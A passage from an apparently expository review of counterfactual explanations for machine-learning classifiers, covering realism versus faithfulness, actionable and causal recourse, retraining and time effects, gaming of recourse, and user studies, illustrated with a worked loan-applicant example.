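Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and δ for a small change to the input. For a linear score, changing every feature by at most ε moves the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the dog photograph example, with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.05, this maximum is 0.01 × 500 = 5, the amount that turned "dog" into "cat". Robust training favours classifiers for which this maximum is small compared with the gap between the classes, so their counterfactuals have to change the picture visibly.

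Augustin, Meinke and Hein found in 2020 that more robust classifiers give more meaningful counterfactuals, according to Altmeyer and colleagues' *Counterfactual Training*. Sevellec and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They used FID, a statistical measure of how far the images were from real images of the target class, where lower is better. The FID was 55.7 with a robust classifier and 62.5 with their usual one. But with the robust classifier, CounterFlow obtained the wanted label for only 83.5% of images, and the classifier was less accurate than the usual one (87.5% against 94.8%).

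Counterfactual training, which runs the gradient search while the classifier is learning, adjusts the weights to minimise

loss(f(x), y) + λ₁[s(x') − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · loss(f(x'ₑ), y) + λ₃[s(x')² + s(x⁺)²]

where s is the network's score for the target class. The second term lowers this score for the counterfactual x' and raises it for x⁺, a real case of that class. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects cancel out. In the third term, x'ₑ is the unfinished counterfactual that serves as an adversarial example, with no feature changed by more than a set amount. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

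Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine data sets. Plausibility improved by around 10% on three tables of housing and credit data. Implausibility, the average distance to real cases of the target class, fell by about 6% for handwritten digits and almost 60% for an artificial data set of concentric circles. The Adult data set showed no significant change on this measure, but improved by 34% on a second one, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real cases. The second measure was too noisy to be informative on the digits.

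With the retrained classifiers, the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual also fell, from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on the credit-card data. Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because the training removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes, and longer searches would succeed more often. That is reasonable if the missing counterfactuals merely exploited flaws in the classifier, but an applicant whose search fails still gets no explanation.

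Ordinary accuracy barely changed on most data sets but fell substantially on one credit data set. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's accuracy there relied partly on meaningless patterns.

### Realism that comes from elsewhere

In the REVISE example, the lender's score gives each pound of savings four times the weight of a pound of income, but the explanation changes income five times as much as savings. Neither the lender nor the applicant would notice that this ratio comes from the generator, whose cases all lie on one line. The lender's weights affect only how far along that line the search goes.

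Now suppose a second lender ignores savings and approves anyone who earns at least £37,800. With the same generator, the applicant would get almost the same counterfactual, an income of £37,800 and savings of £5,600. The two lenders use very different rules, but she couldn't tell that from the counterfactuals. She might also spend months saving £1,600 that wouldn't affect the second lender's decision.

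Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raised this problem as a general objection in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The 2017 method produced an image almost identical to the original, a method that seeks confident predictions produced something like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a convincing 7. All three were valid, because the network gave each a very high probability of being a 7. But REVISE's image suggests that the network has learned what a 7 looks like, despite evidence from the other two that it has not.

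They distinguish two requirements. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real cases of the target class. It is faithful if it could have come from the cases that the classifier itself associates with that class. To find out what those are, they treat the negative of the network's score for the class as an energy, E. They start from random inputs and repeatedly lower the energy while adding a little noise:

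xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2)∇E(xⱼ) + ε · noise

The results are samples of what the network has learned about the class. A counterfactual's average distance from these samples measures how unfaithful it is.

Their search method, ECCCo, needs no generator. It minimises

loss(f(x'), y') + λ₁ · d(x, x') + λ₂ · E(x') + λ₃ · Ω(x')

The energy term draws x' towards inputs that the classifier strongly associates with the target class. The last term penalises uncertainty by using held-out data to find which classes remain plausible for x' under the classifier, and it grows if there are too many. ECCCo is meant to give realistic counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned what realistic cases look like. The lender's linear classifier has learned nothing about which incomes and savings occur together, so ECCCo would move the applicant in the same direction as the 2017 search, but further.

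Altmeyer and colleagues tried ECCCo on two kinds of model for Californian housing data. One was a group of ordinary networks. The other was a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic cases as well as to classify them. Lower numbers are better:

| Classifier | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
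| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, so their realism is weak evidence of which kind of model had learned the data better. ECCCo's were nearly three times as implausible for the ordinary networks as for the joint energy models. For the joint energy models, the conflict between the two requirements almost disappeared.

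Sevellec and colleagues deliberately impaired their image classifier by leaving out a step that rescales its inputs, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. CounterFlow's images still always received the wanted label, and their FID scores changed by less than two points. Sevellec and colleagues count this as a strength because the method does not depend on an accurate classifier, but it is a weakness for an engineer who hopes to use the images to discover that something is wrong. When they trained CounterFlow without the classifier's term in the objective, 68.9% of its images still received the wanted label.

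A generator can also fail to show changes that the classifier would accept. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is very rare in their data. The existing diffusion method added them, and the separate classifier recognised a beard in 75% of the images. Their own method left the faces almost unchanged and succeeded in 1.3%. They describe this as respecting the patterns in the data. But some women have beards, and a user who saw only the images from their method might conclude that the classifier never finds a beard on a woman's face.

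### How strong the objection is

Realistic counterfactuals made with a generator can still expose some of a classifier's defects, such as bias. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise hair colour, one on photographs in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair was a woman, and the other on a less biased set. They then used REVISE, with the same generator for both, to change the hair colour in photographs. With the more biased classifier, the prediction of a separate program that predicts gender changed significantly more often. Because the generator was the same, the difference came from the hair-colour classifiers.

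Sex and hair colour both vary among real faces, so the generator could show that the classifier had confused them. It cannot show that the classifier reacts to a faint pattern of pixels if it never produces that pattern. A generator therefore mainly hides how a classifier behaves on unrealistic inputs, although a very restrictive one, like the single line in the loan example, can also hide which features affect the decision. An applicant who wants advice has little need to know about inputs that no real person could submit. It is a bigger problem for her if the generator adds changes that had no effect on the decision.

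One problem with ECCCo's definition of faithfulness is that it depends on energy, which a classifier's probabilities don't determine. A classifier with several classes turns its scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so adding the same amount to all the scores for an input changes the energy but not the probabilities. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every input and still count as having learned different things. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it does little to settle the energies. Joint energy models are explicitly trained to learn suitable energies, so the measure makes most sense for them.

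ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure because its search lowers the same energy that is used to produce the samples. Even so, it beat the 2017 method by only about 9% on the ordinary networks. For handwritten digits and a simple network, all the methods had unfaithfulness scores between 0.243 and 0.248. Altmeyer and colleagues add that the search sometimes overshoots. They have not applied ECCCo to decision trees, and their faithfulness measure cannot assess trees because it needs gradients.

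The example of the two lenders who send the same explanation is enough to establish the case against generators, even without this measure. Anyone can test for the problem by deliberately damaging the classifier and running the search again. If the explanations look the same as before, they probably reflect the generator rather than the classifier.

### What realism costs in distance

The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual is 3.4 units away, where a unit is £1,000 in either feature. The one on the generator's line is 7.9 units away.

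Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, measured how much farther counterfactuals are from a user's real history when they must be plausible. They studied programs that recommend books, businesses or films. Each explanation lists the past ratings a user would have had to leave out for a recommendation to drop off the list. When the altered history had to be at least as likely as that of the median user, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 2.60 for Amazon book reviews, from 1.65 to 4.16 for Yelp, and almost sixfold for Netflix ratings. They used exact search, so a failure to find nearby counterfactuals probably doesn't explain the increase.

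This requirement is strict, since about half of the real users would fail it. The search returned no counterfactual for 8% of the Amazon cases and 14% of the Yelp cases, and nearly all such failures in the study occurred because none existed. Černý and colleagues also tried adding the likelihood to the objective with a small weight. This raised the distance for Amazon only to 1.16, but it made the histories only slightly more likely.

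A counterfactual farther from the original input means more work for someone who follows the advice, or a longer explanation to read. The nearest counterfactual is not always the best choice, though, because retraining the classifier may remove the quirk that made it work.

### Matching the remedy to the aim

Real cases are the safest starting point for advice. A lender can look for a path to borrowers who repaid, then tell the applicant only about the changes needed for approval. To find these, it can restore each feature to its original value in turn and check whether the model still approves the loan. For the second lender, this would remove the £1,600 of extra savings. An applicant with an unusual background may have no such path, and the lender should then use an ordinary search with fixed limits rather than send her nothing.

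An applicant who suspects an error in her file needs a search that isn't restricted to typical cases. Suppose the file lists a loan she has already repaid. If people with fewer loans usually earn more, a generator may remove the loan and also raise her income, and she will waste time checking an income that is correct. A search that changes one entry at a time would change only the loan.

Engineers who want to understand a classifier should run both an unrestricted search and one that uses a generator. If the unrestricted search changes the label by adding an invisible pattern, but the generator search changes it only by showing a different animal, the classifier relies on something that the realistic picture leaves out. ECCCo is also worth using for networks that have learned to generate data as well as classify it.

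If the unrestricted results are mostly meaningless, retraining the classifier with robust or counterfactual training addresses the cause. Explanations of the new classifier's decisions can then be better, but the lender must still explain earlier refusals using the model that produced them.

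## Making the change one a person can carry out

Suppose a lender refuses a 40-year-old applicant and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had been 30. This counterfactual is plausible, meaning that such a person could exist, since many real 30-year-olds have her income and savings and repay their loans. But it is useless as advice because she cannot become 30. To be actionable, a counterfactual must describe a person this applicant could become.

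### What a person can change

Some features are immutable, such as a person's birthplace. Others change in only one direction. Age rises, and someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one. A credit score can move both ways, but a person can change it only indirectly, for example by paying off a debt. A person could change some other features, such as her marital status, but a lender has no business asking her to.

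Even a change that everyone can make is harder for some people than for others. Saving £3,500 may take a few months for an applicant who lives with her parents and several years for one who pays rent and supports two children. A search program can easily apply a rule such as "age may only rise", but it cannot directly measure how hard it would be for a particular person to save £3,500.

### Searching over permitted actions

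Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built such rules into the search. They were interested in recourse, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by changing features that she can act on. Their method solves

min cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) is favourable and a is in A(x)

where a is a list of changes to the features, and A(x) contains only the changes open to somebody with the data x. The classifier must have a linear score. For each feature that the person can change, the program lists a grid of permitted new values and assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each. Exactly one option per feature can apply, including "no change", and the chosen changes must together raise the score to the threshold. An integer-programming solver then finds the cheapest combination, which took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments.

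If no combination of feasible changes works, the solver proves it. For example, a lender computes 0.05 × income + 0.2 × savings − 3, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and an applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000. If she can raise her income to at most £35,000 and her savings to at most £6,000, doing both gives 1.75 + 1.2 − 3 = −0.05, which is still too low to get her the loan. An ordinary search would have returned an income of £44,000, which she can't reach.

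The proof depends on the limits being accurate. If she could save £6,500, she would reach 0.05 and get the loan. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, so that nobody wrongly concludes that a person has no recourse. The method then gives unrealistic changes a high cost instead of ruling them out.

To measure cost, they compare a feature's old and new positions in the population. If an applicant moves from the 40th percentile of income to the 65th, the cost is 0.25. When they audit a model, they count only the largest such shift among the features a person changes. When they choose suggestions for an individual, they use a formula in which each step gets harder near the top. With natural logarithms, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs log(10/5) = 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs log(50/45) = 0.11. (The printed formula gives both numbers a minus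 sign, evidently by mistake.)

Ustun and colleagues first audited models that predicted whether 30,000 credit-card customers would default. They trained several versions of a logistic regression with increasingly heavy penalties on its weights. Heavier penalties force more weights to zero, which removes features from the model. The error on new cases hardly changed. Everyone rejected under light penalties had some recourse, but fewer people did under heavier ones, because the penalties had removed features that they could have changed. For those who still had recourse, the median difficulty score of the required change rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

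The lack of recourse came from one feature, which recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan. A customer who has defaulted can never change that. If the model used only recent defaults instead, the customer could eventually get a clean record. A developer who picks the most accurate version of the model might never notice that it permanently excludes some people when an almost equally accurate version does not.

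Their second audit used data on 150,000 borrowers. They trained one model on a full sample and another on the same sample without its 14,380 people under 35, because young adults often lack the credit history to appear in such data. Both models gave the favourable outcome to 10% of people. To reverse a refusal, the median young adult would have had to move some feature past 14% of the population under the first model and 66% under the second.

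But these costs are probably too low. The audit treated every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable, including counts of past late payments. The suggestions for one 28-year-old included lowering one such count from one to zero and raising another from zero to one. She cannot undo a late payment, and advising her to make a new one would not be sensible. Stricter rules about which features can change could only have raised the costs or left more people with no recourse.

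The proof that a person has no recourse also depends on the score being linear. For other classifiers, a program can fit a linear approximation near the person's data and search that, but a failed search doesn't prove that the person has no recourse under the real model.

### Actions are not features

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that one action often changes several features at once. Someone who wants a higher income can ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a new job, and each affects the rest of her file differently. A list of permitted changes does not capture these effects, because it treats features as if people changed them one at a time.

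Suppose the lender also adds 0.05 to the score for every year with the current employer, and has adjusted the constant so that the applicant, who has been in her job for four years, still scores −0.7. The explanation is again that she would have got the loan with an income of £44,000, but that figure is wrong for both of the ways she is likely to earn more. If she changes jobs to reach it, she gains 0.7 for the income but loses 0.2 for the four years, and the lender refuses her again. She would need £48,000 in a new job. If she stays and gets a raise in two years' time, the extra years add 0.1, and £42,000 is enough.

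She may not know that her years in the job count. An explanation that mentions only income leaves out the features that must stay the same, so she could follow it exactly and still fail.

Barocas and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell from the training data how hard a change is for a person to make. In their example, one lender's data equate one more year in the job with a $5,000 rise in income, while a competitor's data equate it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would tell her to wait, because $7,000 counts as 1.4 years, and the second would tell her to earn more, because it counts as 0.7. Neither answer takes her own circumstances into account. Ustun and colleagues' percentile measure of difficulty has the same weakness unless an expert adjusts it, which their method allows.

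Changes also have effects that no feature in the model records. A loan applicant might learn from an explanation that she should stay with her employer longer, when she is about to move to a job with better health insurance. Staying would help her get the loan, but she would give up the better insurance, which the lender cannot see. Unrecorded effects can also be favourable. A higher income improves far more of a person's life than her access to credit, so she may sensibly prefer raising her income to making a change that the lender's distance function ranks as smaller.

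A lender could try to account for all this by collecting information about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to invade people's privacy to give them useful choices.

Without that information, the lender has to guess, which gives it power over the applicant. It might offer her a loan at 15% interest if she earned £44,000 and one at 8% if she earned £50,000. If it mentions only the first, she may conclude that 15% is the best she can get. The lender can choose whichever target earns it the most, and the explanation will still be true. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose how they generate explanations, and perhaps giving them a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. The second proposal addresses the problem more directly, because an applicant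 who knows the lender's distance function still doesn't know what the lender left out.

Advice that leaves out immutable features can also hide the main reason for a refusal, just as the sentence about £50,000 hid the penalty for being born abroad. The lender would have to tell the applicant separately which features counted against her.

### How one change causes another

Taking a new job resets an applicant's years of service, so changing one feature can cause another to change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposed searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest counterfactual, and calculating what else that action would change. This needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from the features that cause it and from background factors particular to the person.

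For the loan applicant, suppose that each extra £1,000 of income leads people to hold £100 more in savings. In thousands of pounds, the equations are

income := U₁

savings := 0.1 × income + U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the background factors. The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left, so changing savings would not change income. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out her background factors from her present data. U₁ is 30, and U₂ is 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.
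2. Replace the first equation with the action, for example income := 40, and keep the second.
3. Recalculate the other features. Her savings become 0.1 × 40 + 1 = 5.

She would then score 0.05 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 − 3 = 0, which is exactly enough. So she needs an income of £40,000, whereas the explanation that holds her savings constant gives £44,000. The second figure is correct for how the model would treat a person with an income of £44,000 and savings of £4,000, but it overstates the income she needs by £4,000 a year.

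Ignoring the causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants to raise a rice paddy's yield and is told that a higher site would be better. But moving 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may be no better than before. The researchers prove that changing only the features listed in a counterfactual leads to that counterfactual, in general, only if those features don't affect any others in the model.

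They tested the approach on data on German borrowers, with equations that linked sex, age, loan size and repayment period. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same man aged 38, so as advice it meant waiting six years. The advice from the causal search was to apply the following year for $800 less. He could not set the repayment period himself, but the equations predicted that it would fall to 22 months because the loan was smaller. By their measure of effort, which divides each change by the range of the feature, the causal advice took 42% less effort than waiting six years. Across 50 people, advice taken from nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

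These reductions in effort depend on how accurate the equations are. Karimi and colleagues fitted the equations to the same kind of data by linear regression, then used them to predict what the actions would do. They did not check those predictions with the bank.

Wachter and colleagues also defended doing without a causal model because an accurate one is hard to build and explain. They accepted that counterfactuals from such a model might help experts, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, and said they wanted to show how far one could get with minimal assumptions. But advice from a search without a causal model still rests on the assumption that the features have no effect on each other, or that the applicant can hold the others constant without effort while changing one.

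The practical part of the defence is harder to answer. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known, and add in their survey of recourse that observational data alone cannot determine it. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) still say in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that recovering the causal relations is not always feasible, and that researchers use substitutes such as plausibility.

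A substitute of this kind can give wrong advice. People with higher incomes might have more savings because wealthy parents helped them with both. The data would look the same, but a raise would add nothing to the applicant's savings. If the lender had told her that £40,000 was enough, she would reach it with savings of £4,000, score −0.2 and be refused again. An income of £44,000 would have been enough whether or not a raise increased her savings. The lender can therefore leave out a helpful but uncertain side effect and at worst ask for a larger change than necessary, but leaving out a harmful one, like the lost years of service, makes the advice fail. A lender without a full causal model could at least ask which side effects would hurt the applicant, and include those.

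### While the applicant is making the change

Getting a £14,000 raise takes time, and De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, studied how such delays affect the advice. They assumed that the classifier and the relation between the features and the outcome stay the same, and that only people's circumstances change, through trends such as inflation and through chance events.

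Suppose rising rents reduce the applicant's savings by £500 a year. After two years she earns £44,000, as advised, but has only £3,000 in savings. Her score is 2.2 + 0.6 − 3 = −0.2. She would have needed to earn £48,000, even though the lender has not changed its rule.

De Toni and colleagues proved that the 2017 method and two causal methods can all fail in this way when there is a trend. Adding a safety margin for uncertainty about the person's present data is not enough to prevent this. In their simulations, the share of people for whom the advice still worked after 50 time steps fell as the trend became stronger. The past would stop mattering only if the action replaced every feature at once, which hardly any real action does.

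They also found that, unless the world is fully deterministic, no method can calculate the best action for an individual applicant. A causal method can work out her background factors from her present data, as in the first step above, but not future events such as a redundancy or an inheritance next year. It can instead choose an action that should succeed on average for people in her position at the time she finishes it. De Toni and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, which needs a good forecast of how people's circumstances will develop. For the applicant, the forecast would have to include the £500 a year.

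The lender may also retrain its model. Suppose new data lead it to lower the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.045. The applicant with £44,000 and £4,000 now scores 1.98 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.22. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that advice can fail after much smaller changes, such as retraining a model from a different random start or leaving a single case out of its data.

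One remedy is to find advice that works for even the least favourable model within some range. If the lender expects the weight on income to stay between 0.045 and 0.055, the applicant needs 2.2 / 0.045, or about £48,900. That protects her against the change, but she has to raise her income by £18,900 instead of £14,000, and most of the extra effort will be wasted if the weight stays where it is. Bui and colleagues criticise such methods as too cautious for this reason. They instead approximate the decision boundary near the applicant with a straight one, shift it towards the approved side, and search for the nearest point beyond it. A larger shift makes the advice more likely to work but demands a bigger change from the applicant, and they do not think one setting can suit everybody.

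Barocas and colleagues note that explanations can themselves make retraining necessary. If many borrowers follow the same advice, the data change, and the lender has to fit its model again. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers with £7,500 in savings, and half of them repay. That is the lowest repayment rate it accepts, so it approves people with these savings. It then advises many refused applicants to reach £7,500. Another 100 do so by borrowing from relatives for a week, and only 20 of them repay the lender. Its records now show 70 repayments out of 200, or 35%, and the retrained model refuses people with £7,500. The advice has changed the pattern it relied on, and the next applicant who really saves the money is refused. If the newcomers had repaid as often as the original group, the rate would have stayed at 50%.

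### Stopping halfway

Many people will try again before they have made every change in the explanation. They may have run out of money, or hope that £800 more a month will be enough when the lender suggested £1,000, or read a list of required changes as a list of options. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether people who do this end up making more effort in total. In his model, a person makes a fixed share of the suggested change to each numerical feature, makes each suggested change of category with a certain probability, and then asks for a new decision and a new explanation. This repeats until the decision is favourable.

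If the loan applicant gets halfway, to £37,000, she is still 0.35 short of approval. A search that returns the closest counterfactual will give £44,000 again, so she can continue towards it. A search with a random element may instead suggest saving £1,750 more. Using the earlier median absolute deviations (£8,000 for income and £1,000 for savings), her raise is a distance of 0.875 and the new savings are 1.75, a total of 2.625. Going straight to £44,000 would have been 1.75, so by this measure the change of advice increases her effort by 50%. In the worst case, the advice could keep alternating between two goals and she would never reach either.

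Zhou proved that an exact search for the counterfactual requiring the least effort never has this problem. The target stays the same as the person moves towards it, so stopping on the way cannot increase the total effort. If the target is well past the threshold, stopping can reduce the effort, because she may qualify before she reaches the target. In experiments with two financial data sets and 24 combinations of data, method and settings, the effect differed widely between methods. A lender that uses a random search could avoid the largest increases in effort by saving the first explanation and starting the next search from it.

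All this assumes that moving towards the target helps. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone who waits too long before reapplying to such a lender will reach five years and lose the advantage.

### Fooling the lender or becoming a better borrower

The applicant could also follow the advice about savings by borrowing £3,500 from her brother on the day she applies. Her score would rise from −0.7 to 0, and the lender would approve her. This would change the prediction but not improve her chance of repaying, which might fall because she would have two debts instead of one. König and colleagues give a medical example, which Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven repeat. If a classifier diagnoses Covid from symptoms, cough drops can change the diagnosis without curing the infection.

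Even someone who follows a counterfactual explanation in good faith may get a loan she can't repay, if the model relies on a feature that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it. Ustun and colleagues recognised this danger and proposed filtering the explanations so that lenders recommend only changes that are also likely to improve repayment, which again requires knowing what causes repayment.

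*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) showed that recourse can make a classifier less accurate even if everyone really improves. The argument starts with the most accurate classifier possible, which is usually right about the people it refuses. Recourse moves those people to the nearest counterfactual, which is on the decision boundary, where the classifier is right only half the time.

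They calculate the effect for two equally large groups of people, good and bad risks, whose two features follow overlapping bell curves. Without recourse, the classifier is wrong about 12% of people (the paper rounds this to 0.1). If everyone it refused, half the population, moves to the boundary and takes on the same chances of repaying as other people there, half of them still default, which is 25% of the population. Mistakes among people it had already approved add another 6%, for an error rate of 31%. If the movers' features change but their chances of repaying don't, the lender approves everybody, and the error rate is 50%.

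Fokkema and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, in which they assumed that people's chances did improve to match their new features. These are the error rates for census data with the 2017 search method:

| Classifier | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21% | 30% |
| Five neural networks | 16% | 27% to 38% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 23% |
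| Gradient-boosted trees | 15% | 5% |

The error rate went up for most classifiers but not all. An inaccurate classifier's error rate has less room to rise, since it was already often wrong about the people it refused. Nobody knows what the altered people would have done, so Fokkema and colleagues trained a second classifier on other data to estimate this. Its estimates may be poor for unrealistic counterfactuals, which the 2017 method often produces.

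"The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification" concludes that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that researchers should reconsider it. This goes too far, because it equates harm with classification error. A person whose chance of repaying rises from 10% to 50% is better off, even though the lender is more likely to be wrong in approving her now than it was in refusing her before. Whether the loan is good for her depends on what a default would do to her, which an error rate does not measure.

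The result is still a strong argument against advice that aims at the boundary. If the movers in the bell-curve example moved to a point where 90% of people repay, and became as likely to repay as the people there, only 5% of the population would be movers who default. The total error would be about 11%, slightly less than without recourse. Aiming further doesn't help if people change their features without becoming more likely to repay, because the lender approves the same bad risks however high their scores are.

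A lender that expects people to follow its advice may raise its approval threshold in advance. Suppose everyone who falls short by up to 0.7 makes the recommended change, and nobody else does. The lender can then move the threshold from 0 to 0.7. Applicants who score between 0 and 0.7 now have to improve before they are approved, and the same people get loans as if there had been no recourse. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the changes are superficial, raising the threshold this way cancels the effect of recourse on the error rate and leaves applicants with pointless work. If the changes are genuine, the lender gets better borrowers, but these applicants still do extra work for loans they would have received under the old threshold.

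### What a promise would have to contain

Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could commit to honouring its explanation, and Barocas and colleagues read this as treating a counterfactual as a promise. The promise to the loan applicant might read: "If your income reaches £44,000 within two years and you still have at least £4,000 in savings, we will lend you £10,000 at 8%, whatever model we are using by then."

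The condition about savings matters because she might spend them on making the change. If a £2,000 training course gets her the better job, she will score 2.2 + 0.4 − 3 = −0.4. Ustun and colleagues similarly suggest listing the features that must not change alongside those that must. If the lender counts years of service, it has to state in its promise whether she may change jobs and what income she would then need.

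The lender's promise has to state the loan amount and interest rate, or the lender could keep it by offering a loan that the applicant would never accept. The promise also has to state what evidence the lender will require. Three months of payslips would show that a raise is lasting, and asking for savings that she has held for six months would exclude the money from her brother. These conditions also protect later applicants by making the advice less likely to make the data less reliable.

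If an applicant can make only part of the suggested increase in income, the lender could tell her how much more savings would make up the difference. Each £1,000 of missing income would require £250 more in savings, so an income of £37,000 and savings of £5,750 would also be enough. This is useful to her, but it reveals the ratio of the two weights in the lender's score.

The deadline has to give her enough time to make the change. Until then, the lender bears the risk that a retrained model would refuse her. It can reduce that risk by asking for £48,900 instead of £44,000 or by offering one year instead of two, but either makes the promise less useful to her. Before setting the terms, the lender could check whether earlier applicants who made the same change went on to repay. If no permitted action would get her the loan, the lender should tell her so instead of sending her the nearest counterfactual.

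## Checking the explanation with the people who receive it

A counterfactual is of little use to an applicant who misreads it or bases a bad plan on it, even if the lender promises to honour it. Researchers have rarely checked for these problems. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any tests with users, and about 7% tested the particular properties that their methods were meant to provide.

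Existing experiments measure whether people can predict the model's decisions, whether they choose a good action, and whether they like the explanation. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Predicting the model's decisions

Warren and colleagues tested how well people could predict the verdicts of an app called SafeLimit, which judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's verdict after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the verdict. Everyone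 then judged 40 new cases without help.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the cases were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Counterfactuals raised the number of correct answers by fewer than two out of 40 compared with showing only the verdict, though this gain was statistically significant. People predicted the app's verdicts about equally well with counterfactuals and causal explanations, with no statistically significant difference, but they were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals.

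The counterfactual also contained more information. People could learn from it that 3 units would have been few enough, while the causal sentence included no limit. A causal explanation with the limit might have done just as well.

In all three groups, people improved between the two rounds only on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, and not on units, weight or duration. Income and savings are also numbers with many possible values, so an applicant who reads that £44,000 would have been enough may still be poor at predicting what the lender would decide about somebody else.

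Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app. People who received contrastive rules, which explain why the app gave one answer and not another, said they understood the app better. But they were no better at predicting its advice than people who received no explanations, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

### Learning from the closest counterfactual

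Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn to act better from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They expected the plausible ones to work better, because repeatedly seeing typical cases should teach people what the data look like.

Participants played an online game in which they kept a zoo of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed the aliens, and the pack grew or shrank according to a rule the players did not know. More of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. A decision tree that had learned this rule from data calculated the growth.

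After every second round, the game showed players which diets would have given better results than their last two choices. One group saw the closest better diet. The other saw only diets from the tree's training data, which is how the experiment defined plausible. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and paid them $4 each, with a $2 bonus for the ten best. They excluded 26 for rushing, failing attention checks or giving repetitive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

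The closest group ended with larger packs. The gap was significant only in the last two rounds, when it was 0.69 and then 1.10 standard deviations. Averaged over all 12 rounds, pack sizes did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups took about the same time to choose.

After the game, players said which plants had mattered. Both groups classified about three of the five plants correctly, and random answers would have got 2.5 right on average. So although the closest group fed the aliens better, it was no better at identifying which plants mattered. The two groups also rated the explanations almost equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5), so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

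Kuhl and colleagues suggest that beginners did not know which diets were common on an alien planet, so the plausible ones did not seem plausible to them. Larger changes may also have been harder to take in, and a near miss may have motivated players to try again. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Small changes may also be more informative, because if the better diet differs from the player's in only one plant, that plant must have made the difference.

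### How far the game carries over

The game is a poor test of realism, because the diets that the plausible group never saw were realistic too. The full data contained every possible diet, but Kuhl and colleagues trained the tree on a sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Diets were left out of the sample by chance, whereas a combination of features may be missing from loan data because nobody could have it. The plausible group therefore got longer explanations with no real gain in plausibility.

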